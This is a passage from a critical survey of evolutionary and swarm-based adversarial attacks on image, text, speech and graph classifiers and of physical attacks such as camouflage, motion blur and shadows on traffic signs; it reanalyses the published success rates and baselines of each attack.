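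Mosli and colleagues compare GenAttack with their untargeted results and conclude that the swarm needs fewer queries. But GenAttack is a targeted attack, and *ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) reprints its MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures as targeted results. If that is right, the comparison favours the swarm, because untargeted attacks are easier. In the targeted results, GenAttack was far more successful than the swarm on both datasets and needed about a fifth as many queries on CIFAR-10.

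The movable bound probably accounts for much of the high untargeted success rate. Mosli and colleagues also tested the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images with the bound B fixed and without their refinements. With B = 0.15, three times the usual starting value, a swarm of 10 particles succeeded on 63% of the images. A swarm of 100 succeeded on 96%, but needed 1,618 queries on average.

A revised version of AdversarialPSO, published in 2020, divides the image into blocks and gives each particle a different set of them. All the values in a block change together, so the swarm has far fewer variables to search at first. The attack later switches to smaller blocks. In every round, each particle also gets its own new blocks and directions. If a move lowers the fitness, the attack tries the opposite direction.

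The 2020 abstract of *They Might NOT Be Giants* reports success rates of 98.5% on MNIST, 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on ImageNet. The large improvement on ImageNet is consistent with the earlier results with tiles, although the blocks were not the only change. The title no longer includes "with Fewer Queries", and the abstract describes the number of queries as comparable to that in earlier work.

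In *A Distributed Black-Box Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-Group Particle Swarm Optimization*, Suryanto, Kang and colleagues (2020) tried to stop the particles from gathering around a mediocre solution. They split the swarm into two groups, one drawn more strongly to the swarm's best position and the other to each particle's own best position. When the particles converge, the attack scatters half of each group at random. It succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, but it restarted with a larger bound after each failed search, so the 100% success rate was not measured at a single fixed bound.

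They also spread the attack over several computers that share the best position found. Each computer sends fewer queries, which makes the attack harder for the target's operator to notice. In a demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, they changed the settings until the attack worked, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Particle swarms can search over more than pixel values. The TextAttack library includes a swarm attack that substitutes words, and researchers have used swarms to position shadows on road signs.

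### ABCAttack and its bees

Karaboga proposed the artificial bee colony algorithm in 2005. The candidates are "food sources", and three kinds of bee search for better ones. Cao and colleagues' ABCAttack keeps ten food sources and works as follows:

1. An employed bee visits each food source x, picks another source y at random, and tries the point x + φ(x − y), where φ is a random number between −1 and 1. It keeps the new point only if it is better.
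2. Onlooker bees choose among the sources at random, according to their fitness, and search near the chosen ones in a similar way.
3. If a source has not improved after about ten attempts, a scout bee replaces it with a new random one.

The bee colony algorithm has no velocity, and a source never moves to a worse point. The employed bee's rule is very close to differential evolution. Setting both a and b to the current candidate in differential evolution's formula a + F(b − c), and making F random, gives the bee's formula, and the new point competes with its parent in the same way. Cao and colleagues also let a growing share of the bees start from the best source instead of their own, as a long-established variant of differential evolution does. The scouts are the clearest difference from differential evolution. The onlookers have little effect in the algorithm as Cao and colleagues print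 it, because their probabilities of searching add up to 1, so on average only one searches per round.

ABCAttack uses a fixed perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Its untargeted attacks had success rates of 100% on MNIST and 98.6% on CIFAR-10, averaging 629 and 330 queries. Its targeted attacks had success rates of 94.9% and 82.3%, averaging 1,695 and 851 queries. Cao and colleagues emphasise that ZOO needed about 600 times as many queries on MNIST, but this figure, like the one in GenAttack's comparison, includes the queries ZOO made after its first success. Their other baselines include GenAttack, attacks through substitute models, and AdversarialPSO's 2019 results.

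The ABCAttack paper does not compare its method with Square Attack, which had been public for more than two years. On ImageNet with ε = 0.05, ABCAttack fooled Inception-v3 on 90.0% of images with an average of 2,759 queries. Square Attack's published average against the same network at the same ε is 197 queries, and it almost never fails. ABCAttack did better on smaller images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 98.4% success and an average of 899 queries, but that is still more than four times Square Attack's average.

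ABCAttack's average query count also includes only successful attacks, which makes an attack that fails on hard images look more efficient. If each failure on the larger images used the full allowance of 30,000 queries, the average with failures included would be about 5,500, twice the reported figure.

Cao and colleagues say that mixing the two search rules saved up to about 300 queries compared with using either alone, but they omit the results for lack of space. In the paper's published peer reviews, the two reviewers asked for running times, other query limits and a discussion of the parameters, but neither asked for a comparison with random search.

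The tests on defended networks are more relevant to gradient masking. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generator can produce, which makes the gradient hard to follow. ABCAttack succeeded on 62.4% of MNIST images against it, compared with 45% for BPDA, a white-box attack that approximates the missing gradient. But it is unclear whether the perturbation budgets were comparable. The paper lists 0.031 for this test, while the table sent to the reviewers seems to give 0.3. Cao and colleagues concede that ABCAttack is generally less successful against defended models, especially adversarially trained ones, than the specialised attacks used in earlier research.

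### BANA, a swarm in name only

*A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called BANA. Despite the title, BANA uses a genetic algorithm with tournament selection, crossover and random mutation. No candidate moves towards the best position found so far, so BANA is an evolutionary attack rather than a swarm attack in the usual sense.

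Its most distinctive feature is the fitness function, which the search minimises:

F = D + M · loss

D is the distance from the original image, and the loss is the amount by which the network still favours the correct answer, or zero once the attack has succeeded. M is a very large number. With M = 1,000, a candidate with a distance of 3 and a loss of 0.02 scores 3 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 23, while one with a distance of 9 and no loss scores 9. The search therefore first looks for an image that fools the network, however large the change, and then makes the change smaller.

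BANA succeeded on all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images when the networks were undefended, but it had no limit on perturbation size. Liu and colleagues compare it with no other black-box attack, only with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which also always succeeded and made changes less than half as large. Against a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of the changes was 0.82 for BANA and 0.33 for the white-box attack. Liu and colleagues give no query counts, but their settings imply 20,000 queries per image on MNIST and 40,000 on CIFAR-10.

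They also tested BANA against defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images, and they suggest its randomness may be the reason. But Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images against the same defence, so an attacker doesn't need randomness to defeat it.

### The case against animal metaphors

Labels such as BANA's make it hard to tell which methods are related. Huawei's (2019) security toolkit includes a version of AdversarialPSO whose documentation even classes particle swarms as a kind of differential evolution. Optimisation researchers have argued about this problem for years.

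The best-known criticism of these methods is in *Metaheuristics: the metaphor exposed* (2015), by the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen. A metaheuristic is a general recipe for searching, such as a genetic algorithm. Sörensen argued that the many methods named after animals and other natural or human processes were harming the field, because the metaphors let researchers present old ideas as new. One example is harmony search, which describes candidates as musicians improvising together. Weyland had argued in 2010 that it was a special case of an evolution strategy. Sörensen also criticised papers that tried to beat competitors on benchmarks without explaining why a method works.

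Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2023) examined six popular algorithms named after grey wolves, moths, whales, fireflies, bats and antlions. They rewrote each one in ordinary mathematical terms and compared its parts with those of older methods. They found that all six use only ideas already known from particle swarms and evolutionary algorithms.

The grey wolf optimizer, which researchers have also used for adversarial attacks, shows what such an analysis involves. Each wolf at position x looks at the three best positions, the "alpha", "beta" and "delta" wolves. For each leader L it computes

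y = L − A · |C·L − x|

and then moves to the average of the three results. A is a random number between −a and a, where a falls from 2 to 0 during the search, and C is a random number between 0 and 2. Without the wolves, this is a swarm that follows three good positions instead of one and takes smaller random steps over time. Even the absolute value makes no real difference, since A is as likely to be negative as positive.

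The factor C has the undesirable effect of making the algorithm settle more easily at zero than anywhere else. If every wolf and every leader is at 0.5, C·L − x can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the wolves scatter again. If they are all at 0, the difference is always 0 and they stay there. This bias helps on the many test problems that have their solution at zero. In an attack, zero could mean an unchanged pixel or a black one, depending on whether the candidates are lists of changes or whole images.

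Defenders of these methods reply that results matter more than names. Saka, Hasançebi and Geem (2016), writing about structural engineering, asked what is wrong with a metaphor if the method gives designers efficient and reliable solutions. Geem co-invented harmony search. They have a point, since particle swarms and genetic algorithms also began as metaphors, and a new combination of known parts can work better than the originals. But judging methods by their results requires fair comparisons, which are mostly missing for the attacks described here.

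### What to look for in a new attack

When an attack is named after another animal, a reader can first describe its candidates, steps and selection in plain words. If the update rule turns out to be differential evolution or particle swarm optimization, the attack may still be useful, but its name is no reason to expect it to find different adversarial examples.

An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of an attack and leaves the rest alone, can also help show whether the swarm contributes to the result. The most informative version would replace the pull towards the best positions with random moves, while keeping the same starting pattern, blocks and number of queries. None of the swarm attacks above came with such a test, so a good result could come from the blocks or a growing budget instead of the swarm.

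The attack should also be compared with a simple baseline whose settings have been tuned with equal care. Square Attack is the obvious choice for an L-infinity budget, and Sparse-RS for attacks that change few pixels. Beating ZOO is no longer informative. The attack and its baseline need the same ε and query limit, and the results should include the failures.

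## Attacks on text, speech and graphs

An image attack can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53, but there are no intermediate values between the words "film" and "movie". A text model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. A small step along that gradient usually produces an embedding that matches no word, and the nearest different word may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of substituting it. The gradient can still show which words matter most, but it is a poor guide to what should replace them.

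An attacker can't spread tiny changes over a whole text, because readers can see every replaced word. The attacker must instead choose a combination of word substitutions. A sentence of 10 words with four permitted substitutes for each has 5¹⁰ − 1, or almost 9.8 million, altered versions. An evolutionary attack can search these directly.

### Evolving sentences from near-synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm much like GenAttack's, with sentences as candidates. Crossover takes each word at random from one of two parents. Mutation is more elaborate:

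1. Pick a word at random, with better odds for words that have many near-synonyms.
2. Find up to eight close neighbours in an embedding adjusted to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best, according to a separate language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

The attack targeted two models. One, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence), judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. The other model judged whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. The attack succeeded on 70% of these pairs and replaced 23% of the words in the second sentence, which was about nine words long.

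In one pair, the first sentence describes a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the second reads "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The model correctly answered that the second follows from the first. When the attack replaced "runner" with "racer", the model changed its answer to contradiction.

To test whether the population helped, Alzantot and colleagues also applied the mutation repeatedly without a population. This baseline succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed more words. But it chose the words to replace at random, so it was weaker than a greedy search that tries every word.

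Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested the stricter requirement that the changes preserve meaning. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two results are compatible, since a review can stay negative while its details change.

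Morris and colleagues tightened the rules on substitutes in TextFooler, a greedy word-replacement attack, until judges agreed on average that the substitutes preserved the meaning. Its success rate on film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. A high success rate may therefore come from loose rules on substitutes rather than a good search.

### A swarm with a larger vocabulary

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the substitutes and the search. The substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes each meaning of a word with basic units called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and a meaning of one has the same sememes as a meaning of the other. HowNet gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with three or four from embeddings or from WordNet, a standard thesaurus.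 Not all of them are near-synonyms. WordNet has no substitutes for "pie", while HowNet has dozens, including "cheese" and "popcorn".

Their search uses a particle swarm, in which a candidate's velocity sets the probability that it copies each word from the best sentences found so far. The printed formula seems to have its signs reversed, because it makes copying less likely where the candidate's word differs from the best one.

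The attack fooled an LSTM on 100% of film reviews of up to 100 words, 93.8% of single sentences from reviews and 73.4% of sentence pairs. Against BERT, an early transformer, the rates were 98.7%, 91.2% and 78.9%. It replaced about 4% of the words in the longer reviews and 8% to 12% in the other texts. In every test, it replaced fewer words than the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

Replacing WordNet with HowNet and replacing the greedy search with a swarm both made the attack more successful. On single sentences, a greedy search with WordNet fooled BERT 64.6% of the time. Switching to HowNet raised this to 74.8%, and then switching to the swarm raised it to 91.2%. Against the LSTM, HowNet's larger vocabulary helped more than the swarm did.

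The size of the swarm's advantage over a genetic algorithm is harder to determine. In Zang and colleagues' results table, the row for HowNet with the genetic algorithm has the same six figures as the row for embeddings with the swarm, so at least one row is probably a copying error. With WordNet substitutes, the swarm's success rates were 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points higher than the genetic algorithm's. Both methods had 60 candidates and 20 rounds, but they made different numbers of queries, because each particle tries substitutes for every word in a round, while each genetic candidate tries them for only one.

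Human judges assigned the original sentiment to 70.5% of the sentences the swarm attack altered to fool the LSTM, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences. If an altered sentence counts as a success only when judges still assign it the original sentiment, the attack's success rate falls from 93.8% to about 66%. Judges assigned the original sentiment to about the same share of the genetic attack's sentences.

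In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked people to carry out the same kind of attack by hand on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using 170 film reviews. People succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, the genetic attack on 38.2% and the swarm attack on all of them. Among successes that kept the sentiment, people averaged 10.9 queries, the genetic attack 3,558 and the swarm attack 140,956.

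The human figure understates the number of queries because it leaves out those used to show people which words influenced the model most. Only 58% of people's successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for the swarm attack.

### The same words with different searches

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared search algorithms more systematically. They fixed the permitted word substitutes and the rules for preserving meaning, and changed only the search algorithm. They repeated the comparison with substitutes from word embeddings, HowNet and WordNet.

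The simplest method deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's score changes, then replaces words, starting with those that changed the score most. Greedy search tries every permitted replacement of every word, keeps the best altered text and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts at each step, eight in the widest version. The table shows success rates and average query counts against BERT, with replacements taken from WordNet.

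| Search | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | 54.3%, 238 | 54.0%, 40 | 46.7%, 30 |
| Greedy | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 | 49.6%, 19 |
| Beam, eight texts | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 | 52.6%, 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 52.2%, 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 | 51.9%, 975 |

Beam search matched the genetic algorithm and the swarm method on the two sets of short texts, using a fraction of their queries. The swarm method did best on the much longer Yelp reviews but needed three times as many queries as beam search.

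These runs had no common query limit. When Yoo and colleagues compared the methods at equal limits, the genetic algorithm and the swarm did worse than greedy and beam search, at limits of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp reviews and 3,000 on film-review sentences. Word ranking was the best choice when very few queries were allowed, except on sentence pairs, where the initial ranking used more queries than it saved.

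Across the 15 settings compared, the genetic algorithm used more queries than the widest beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Beam search also changed fewer words. On Yelp, in the setting above, it changed 4.5% of words, compared with 6.7% for the genetic algorithm and 9.7% for the swarm.

Morris and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with TextFooler's word ranking under identical rules. The genetic algorithm had a higher attack success rate, 95.0% versus 91.1% with loose rules and 12.0% versus 10.6% with strict ones, but it used at least 40 times as many queries.

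The results are evidence against random mutation and crossover when an attacker can feasibly test every single-word replacement, but not against keeping several candidates, since beam search also keeps a small population. A sentence of 10 words with four substitutes each has only 40 such replacements, whereas an image has far too many possible changes to test them all at every step.

Researchers still develop genetic attacks on text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which uses the model's logits and picks replacement words by their embeddings. It changes almost twice as many words as the two methods it was compared with. Evolutionary search is also used to test the safety of large language models, as Dong and colleagues describe in their survey.

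### Speech

Sound is closer to images than to text, because an attacker can change every value in a recording slightly. The difficulty is that a speech recogniser often returns only a transcript, and the number of wrong words in the transcript has no useful gradient.

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, evolved whole recordings using only the transcripts produced by the speech recogniser. Each of the 32,000 values in a two-second clip is a gene. The algorithm searches for recordings that change the transcript as much as possible and the sound as little as possible. It measures the change in sound by comparing features that summarise the frequencies in short slices of the recording. Like LMOA, the multi-objective attack on images, it keeps the candidates that best balance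 the two goals.

They attacked two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Kaldi, with 100 clips and report that errors rose by up to 980%. They seem to count wrong words per clip, rather than the usual share of words that are wrong. On DeepSpeech, the average rose from 0.5 to 5.4. The clips appear to average about five words, so the transcripts were almost entirely wrong. On Kaldi, the average rose from 1.0 to 4.68. The altered recordings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals.

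Targeted attacks, which were meant to produce a chosen phrase, were less exact. One with the target "all of these" produced "all of these shapes". The average distance from the target phrase on DeepSpeech is 1.5 words in the paper's results table but 1.0 in its text.

In a test, 27 listeners could tell altered recordings from originals no better than by guessing, although 27% noticed ticks in the background. Their transcripts of the altered clips contained 1.5 wrong words on average. Khare and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack did not disturb listeners, but they give no figure for the original clips, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

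*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) applies evolutionary search to the smallest version of Whisper, a newer transformer-based recogniser. The search evolves synthetic speech instead of altering a recording. The baselines include white-box PGD and the same evolutionary search run directly on the waveform, which isolates the effect of using a speech synthesiser.

### Graphs

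A graph neural network classifies items by their own features and their connections. In a citation graph, the items (nodes) are papers and the connections (edges) are citations, so the network can infer a paper's topic partly from the papers linked to it. An attacker tries to cause errors by adding or removing a few edges.

An edge is either present (1) or absent (0). Gradient attacks let it take any value in between, follow the gradient, and then convert the result back into whole edges. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) identifies two problems with this method. First, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an edge, and adding the whole edge can have the opposite effect. Second, the gradient rates each edge separately. Suppose adding either edge A or edge B alone lowers a node's margin by 0.1, but adding both raises it by 0.2. A gradient attack could select both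 edges, while a search that tests the pair would reject it.

EvA is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are lists of edges to flip. Its fitness function is the network's accuracy on the attacked nodes. A gradient attack has to replace that accuracy with a smooth approximation. Mutation swaps an edge in the list for another that touches an attacked node, preferably a node the network still classifies correctly.

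The table shows the accuracy of a standard graph network on CoraML, a citation graph, at three budgets, each a percentage of the edges attached to the attacked nodes. PRBCD was the strongest earlier gradient attack, and LRBCD is a version of it that also limits how many edges any node can gain.

| Attack | 2% of edges | 10% of edges | 20% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvA | 69.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
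| PRBCD | 73.2% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA, limit per node | 69.8% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| LRBCD, limit per node | 75.9% | 64.4% | 57.4% |

EvA also beat PRBCD on networks trained to resist such attacks. Giving PRBCD more steps and memory did not noticeably improve its results, so a smaller computing budget alone does not explain why it did worse.

Attacks on single nodes support the explanation about interacting edges. PRBCD did better when it could flip only one edge, so no flips could interact, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to 10 flips per node, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes in CoraML, while EvA failed on two.

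However, a version of EvA close to an older genetic attack by Dai and co-workers did far worse than PRBCD, leaving the accuracy at 76.9% with the 10% budget. Its fitness function was cross-entropy, a common training loss, which can waste flips on nodes that the network already gets wrong. Using accuracy as the fitness instead lowered the figure to 48.3%, and the better mutation lowered it to 42.0%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of fitness function. These results support searching over real edge flips instead of following a gradient, but they don't establish that a genetic algorithm is the best way to search.

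Large graphs are harder to attack because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation graph, EvA with a 1% budget reduced accuracy to 66.9%, slightly less effective than PRBCD, which reduced it to 66.3%. Attacking the nodes in smaller groups, one after another, improved EvA's result to 61.1%. This also helped PRBCD, but EvA still lowered accuracy more.

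Because EvA needs no gradient, it can also optimize for goals that are hard to approximate with a smooth function. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it to reduce the number of nodes with a robustness certificate, a guarantee that the prediction won't change within a stated budget. The network's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. They acknowledge that some real attackers could not use EvA because it sends so many candidate graphs through the network.

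## Physical attacks using camouflage, movement and shadows

A physical attack changes an object, its movement or the light falling on it before a camera captures the scene. The attacker cannot control individual pixel values, and the attack has to work across different distances, angles and lighting conditions. A perturbation budget is of little use here because paint can greatly change every pixel of an object.

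### Robots painted like butterflies

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, took their idea from the praying mantis, which matches the colour of the plants around it and rocks like a plant in the wind when it moves. They wanted to use colouring and movement in the same way to fool a network.

They filmed three flapping-wing robots of identical shape, each with a bird's body and a tail like a small aircraft's. The first had orange wings with black stripes, copied from a butterfly. The second was white and kept its original design, apart from a few black dots on the wings. The third was black with a few white dots.

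The standard version of Inception-v3 labelled the video frames as butterflies, necklaces, umbrellas and other things, but never as birds. None of its classes fitted the robots well, so Xi and colleagues retrained it on nine classes, including bird, butterfly and robot. They did this three times, each time training the robot class on video frames of two robots and testing on the third.

| Test robot | Frames | Labelled butterfly | Labelled robot | Other labels |
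|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 240 | 233 | 7 | 0 |
| White | 264 | 182 | 82 | 0 |
| Black | 203 | 1 | 195 | 7 |

Xi and colleagues trained the network's robot class on videos of one white robot and one black robot, then tested it on an orange one. Any striped wings in the training data were on real butterflies. In a plot of the images, each robot's frames form a small, tight cluster, so the network could learn very little from two videos about how robots vary. Xi and colleagues conclude that a network unpredictably assigns one label when an object combines several patterns, and that camouflage on a moving object is a successful attack, but the limited training data is a simpler explanation for their results.

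The labels may therefore show only that the network generalised badly from two examples. A robot in an equally unfamiliar pattern that resembles no animal would have helped to separate this from the effect of the butterfly pattern. Similarly, without frames of the white robot from before Xi and colleagues added the dots, it is unclear whether the dots had anything to do with the 182 butterfly labels. The frame counts also overstate the evidence, because frames from one video are very similar. The experiment has at most three independent observations, one per robot.

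### Why the detector missed the robots

Xi and colleagues also ran the videos through YOLOv3, an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels it. YOLOv3 detected nothing in two of the videos. In the third, it briefly labelled the black robot's tail as two remote controls while the robot was flying with its back steadily towards the camera.

They believe that the flapping reduced the dependency between successive frames. This cannot explain the failure, because YOLOv3 processes each frame separately. They also mention that the flapping blurred many frames and that the robots kept turning, which are more plausible causes.

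Another possible cause is that the detector had no suitable label. The label "remote" suggests that they used the standard version of YOLOv3, whose 80 classes come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and include birds and aeroplanes but not robots or butterflies. When they used a version with thousands of classes on single frames, it put a box around part of the white robot's wings in one example, but labelled them a clock.

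Xi and colleagues do not report filming the robots at rest as a simple control. If YOLOv3 had missed them then too, movement could not have been the reason. They also argue that an effective physical attack must "break any AI systems, both present and future ones", but they tested only one classifier and one detector, so their experiment does not show whether another classifier or detector would make the same mistakes.

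### Motion blur

Motion blur occurs because a camera collects light for a short time while the object or the camera moves. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, imitated it by shifting an image in N small steps and taking a weighted average of the copies:

x′ = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_N x_N

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, and the weights k add up to 1. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging the image with a copy shifted one pixel to the right, with equal weights, gives 0.5 for both the second and third pixels, so the bright dot becomes a short streak.

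The attack uses another network to separate the main object from the background, and assigns each its own direction and distance of movement. It then adjusts the movements and the weights by following the gradient, which makes it a white-box attack. Only the form of the change it makes to the image is based on movement.

The table shows how often the blurred images fooled four classifiers. Guo and colleagues always optimised the motion blur on Inception-v3. The first three rows are for ImageNet-style photographs, and the last two are for cars in AirSim, a simulator in which they could control the camera exactly.

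| Type of blur | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Defocus blur | 30.0% | 16.8% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Optimised motion blur | 65.6% | 31.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| Simulated cars, computed blur | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Simulated cars, moving camera | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Gaussian blur is a useful control because it is not optimised to fool a network. Optimised motion blur had nearly twice the success rate of Gaussian blur on Inception-v3, but its success rate was only 7 to 11 percentage points higher on the other three networks. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be damage that any strong blur would cause. Motion blur in a random direction would have been a closer control, but the comparison does not include it.

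In the simulator, Guo and colleagues chose a view from which the classifier recognised each car correctly. They computed a blur that fooled the classifier, moved the camera along the corresponding path, and averaged the pictures taken on the way. A real camera blurs the object and background together and cannot weight parts of the exposure differently, so they used a single movement for both and equal weights.

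The moving camera fooled Inception-v3 on 85.3% of the cars. This is much better evidence that movement can fool a network than the robot videos are, since the same network recognised the cars in sharp images. But the attack transferred poorly when the camera actually moved. It fooled the other networks only 10% to 15% of the time, while the computed blurs had fooled them more than 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues also fooled Inception-v3 with a blurred phone photograph of a cup, adjusting the phone's movement by hand.

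Training on adversarial noise did little to protect networks against the computed blur. The blur succeeded on 41% to 49% of photographs against three networks trained this way, compared with 7% to 16% for FGSM.

### Shadows placed by a swarm

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a triangular shadow. Six numbers define each candidate shadow: the coordinates of the triangle's corners. Inside the triangle, the attack multiplies each pixel's lightness by a factor k and leaves its colour unchanged. They usually set k to 0.43, the average in a collection of real shadows, so a lightness of 80 falls to about 34.

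The search minimises a fitness function, the classifier's probability for the correct sign. Zhong and colleagues first tried ZOO's gradient estimates. These were unreliable because the triangle's corners have whole-number coordinates and each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so moving a corner slightly can leave the image unchanged. The researchers then switched to a particle swarm and allowed up to four restarts.

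The swarm succeeded on 98.23% of images from LISA, a set of US road signs, with an average of 91 queries. On GTSRB, a set of German signs, it succeeded on 90.47% with an average of 127 queries. With a much fainter shadow (k = 0.70), the rates fell to 72.71% and 66.73%. Zhong and colleagues did not compare the swarm with randomly placed triangles. Suitable positions seem to be common, since the swarm needed few queries, so a random search might have done nearly as well.

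For physical tests, Zhong and colleagues looked for shadows that still fooled the classifier after random changes in brightness, perspective, sharpness and shadow strength. They used a piece of cardboard to cast one onto a US 25 mph sign and filmed the sign while approaching it. The classifier misread all 220 frames, and read 95.91% of them as a 35 mph sign. Indoors, with a flashlight and four different signs, it misread 95% to 100% of the frames. But the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in each outdoor frame, so that test did not include the detector a car would need to find the sign.

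In a simulation of the moving sun, the classifier read a German 30 km/h sign correctly until 8:28:07 in the morning, then as 80 km/h and later as 20 km/h, and correctly again after 8:30:52. The same sign was in shadow at other times without being misread, so the position of the shadow must matter.

Retraining the networks with random shadows reduced the attack's success rate from 98.27% to 59.07% on LISA and from 90.47% to 74.43% on GTSRB. Successful attacks also needed several times as many queries, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Random shadows take little computation to generate, so retraining with them is a practical partial defence.

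Zhong and colleagues did not test shadows made for one network on another. It is also uncertain how well such attacks would work in a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing academic attacks could succeed every time against certain functions of certain commercial products, but that this did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so an attack has to do more than disrupt detection in some of the frames.

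### Blending into the background

The robots' paint imitated another animal, but camouflage can also imitate the background. Two studies measured how much of its effect comes from blending in and how much from optimising it against a detector.

*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) describes a two-stage attack that camouflages simulated people. The first stage paints the figure so that its pixels differ as little as possible from the scene behind it, without using a detector. The second repaints the surface using YOLOv3's gradient. In a forest, the first stage alone succeeded on 31.2% of images, and both stages together succeeded on 76.2%. In a desert, the rates were 70.2% and 90.0%.

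The figure's surface consists of 1,840 small faces. When the attack may repaint only some of them, it uses differential evolution to choose which ones. With 800 faces repainted, a selection found by differential evolution succeeded on 67.2% of images, compared with 59.4% for a random selection. However, the settings allowed differential evolution to evaluate about 220 selections, and the paper does not state how many random selections were tried. A comparison with the best of 220 random selections would have been fairer.

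When the attack used YOLOv3 to repaint the whole surface, it succeeded on 87% to 93% of images against YOLOv5, but on only 23% to 49% against Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different design. There was no physical test.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. One strategy copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, as a chameleon does. The other copies something typical of the whole scene, much as some grasshoppers resemble dry leaves, so the vehicle would not need repainting whenever it moved.

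Average precision, the measure of the attack's effect, falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. On COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 85.6% for the original vehicles. Blending alone lowered it to 67.2% with the chameleon strategy and 65.1% with the grasshopper strategy. Adding the detector's gradient to the training lowered it further, to 15.0% and 16.6% respectively. Most of the effect therefore came from the optimisation rather than the strategy borrowed from animals.

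The optimised camouflage also worked on detectors that Fang and colleagues had not used to make it. Averaged over both strategies, repainting vehicles to fool Faster R-CNN lowered the average precision of ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, from 91.4% to 40.0%, and that of YOLOv8 from 90.7% to 39.0%. It also lowered multimodal language models' accuracy at recognising that a vehicle was present from 87.5% to 31.8%.

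It is less clear how many of these images are adversarial examples, because if people also overlook the vehicle, the detector has only failed at a hard task. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three repainted vehicles best matched a reference style, and most chose the one produced by Fang and colleagues' method. This comparison measures how well the style matches, but not whether people could still find the vehicle.

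In a small physical test, they projected 15 camouflaged images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and counted all 15 as successes against Faster R-CNN. But for COCO scenes they counted a detection only if its confidence exceeded 0.806, and some vehicles may have scored as high as 0.71. Some of these vehicles could have counted as detected at the 0.5 threshold common in other studies.

### Vehicle paint optimised for many views

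Most recent vehicle camouflage is a pattern covering the vehicle, optimised to stop detectors from recognising it rather than to blend in with the surroundings. In 2020, Wu and co-workers searched for such patterns with a genetic algorithm because they could not compute a gradient through the software that rendered the car. Newer methods use differentiable renderers, so they can compute the gradient of the detector's output with respect to the pattern.

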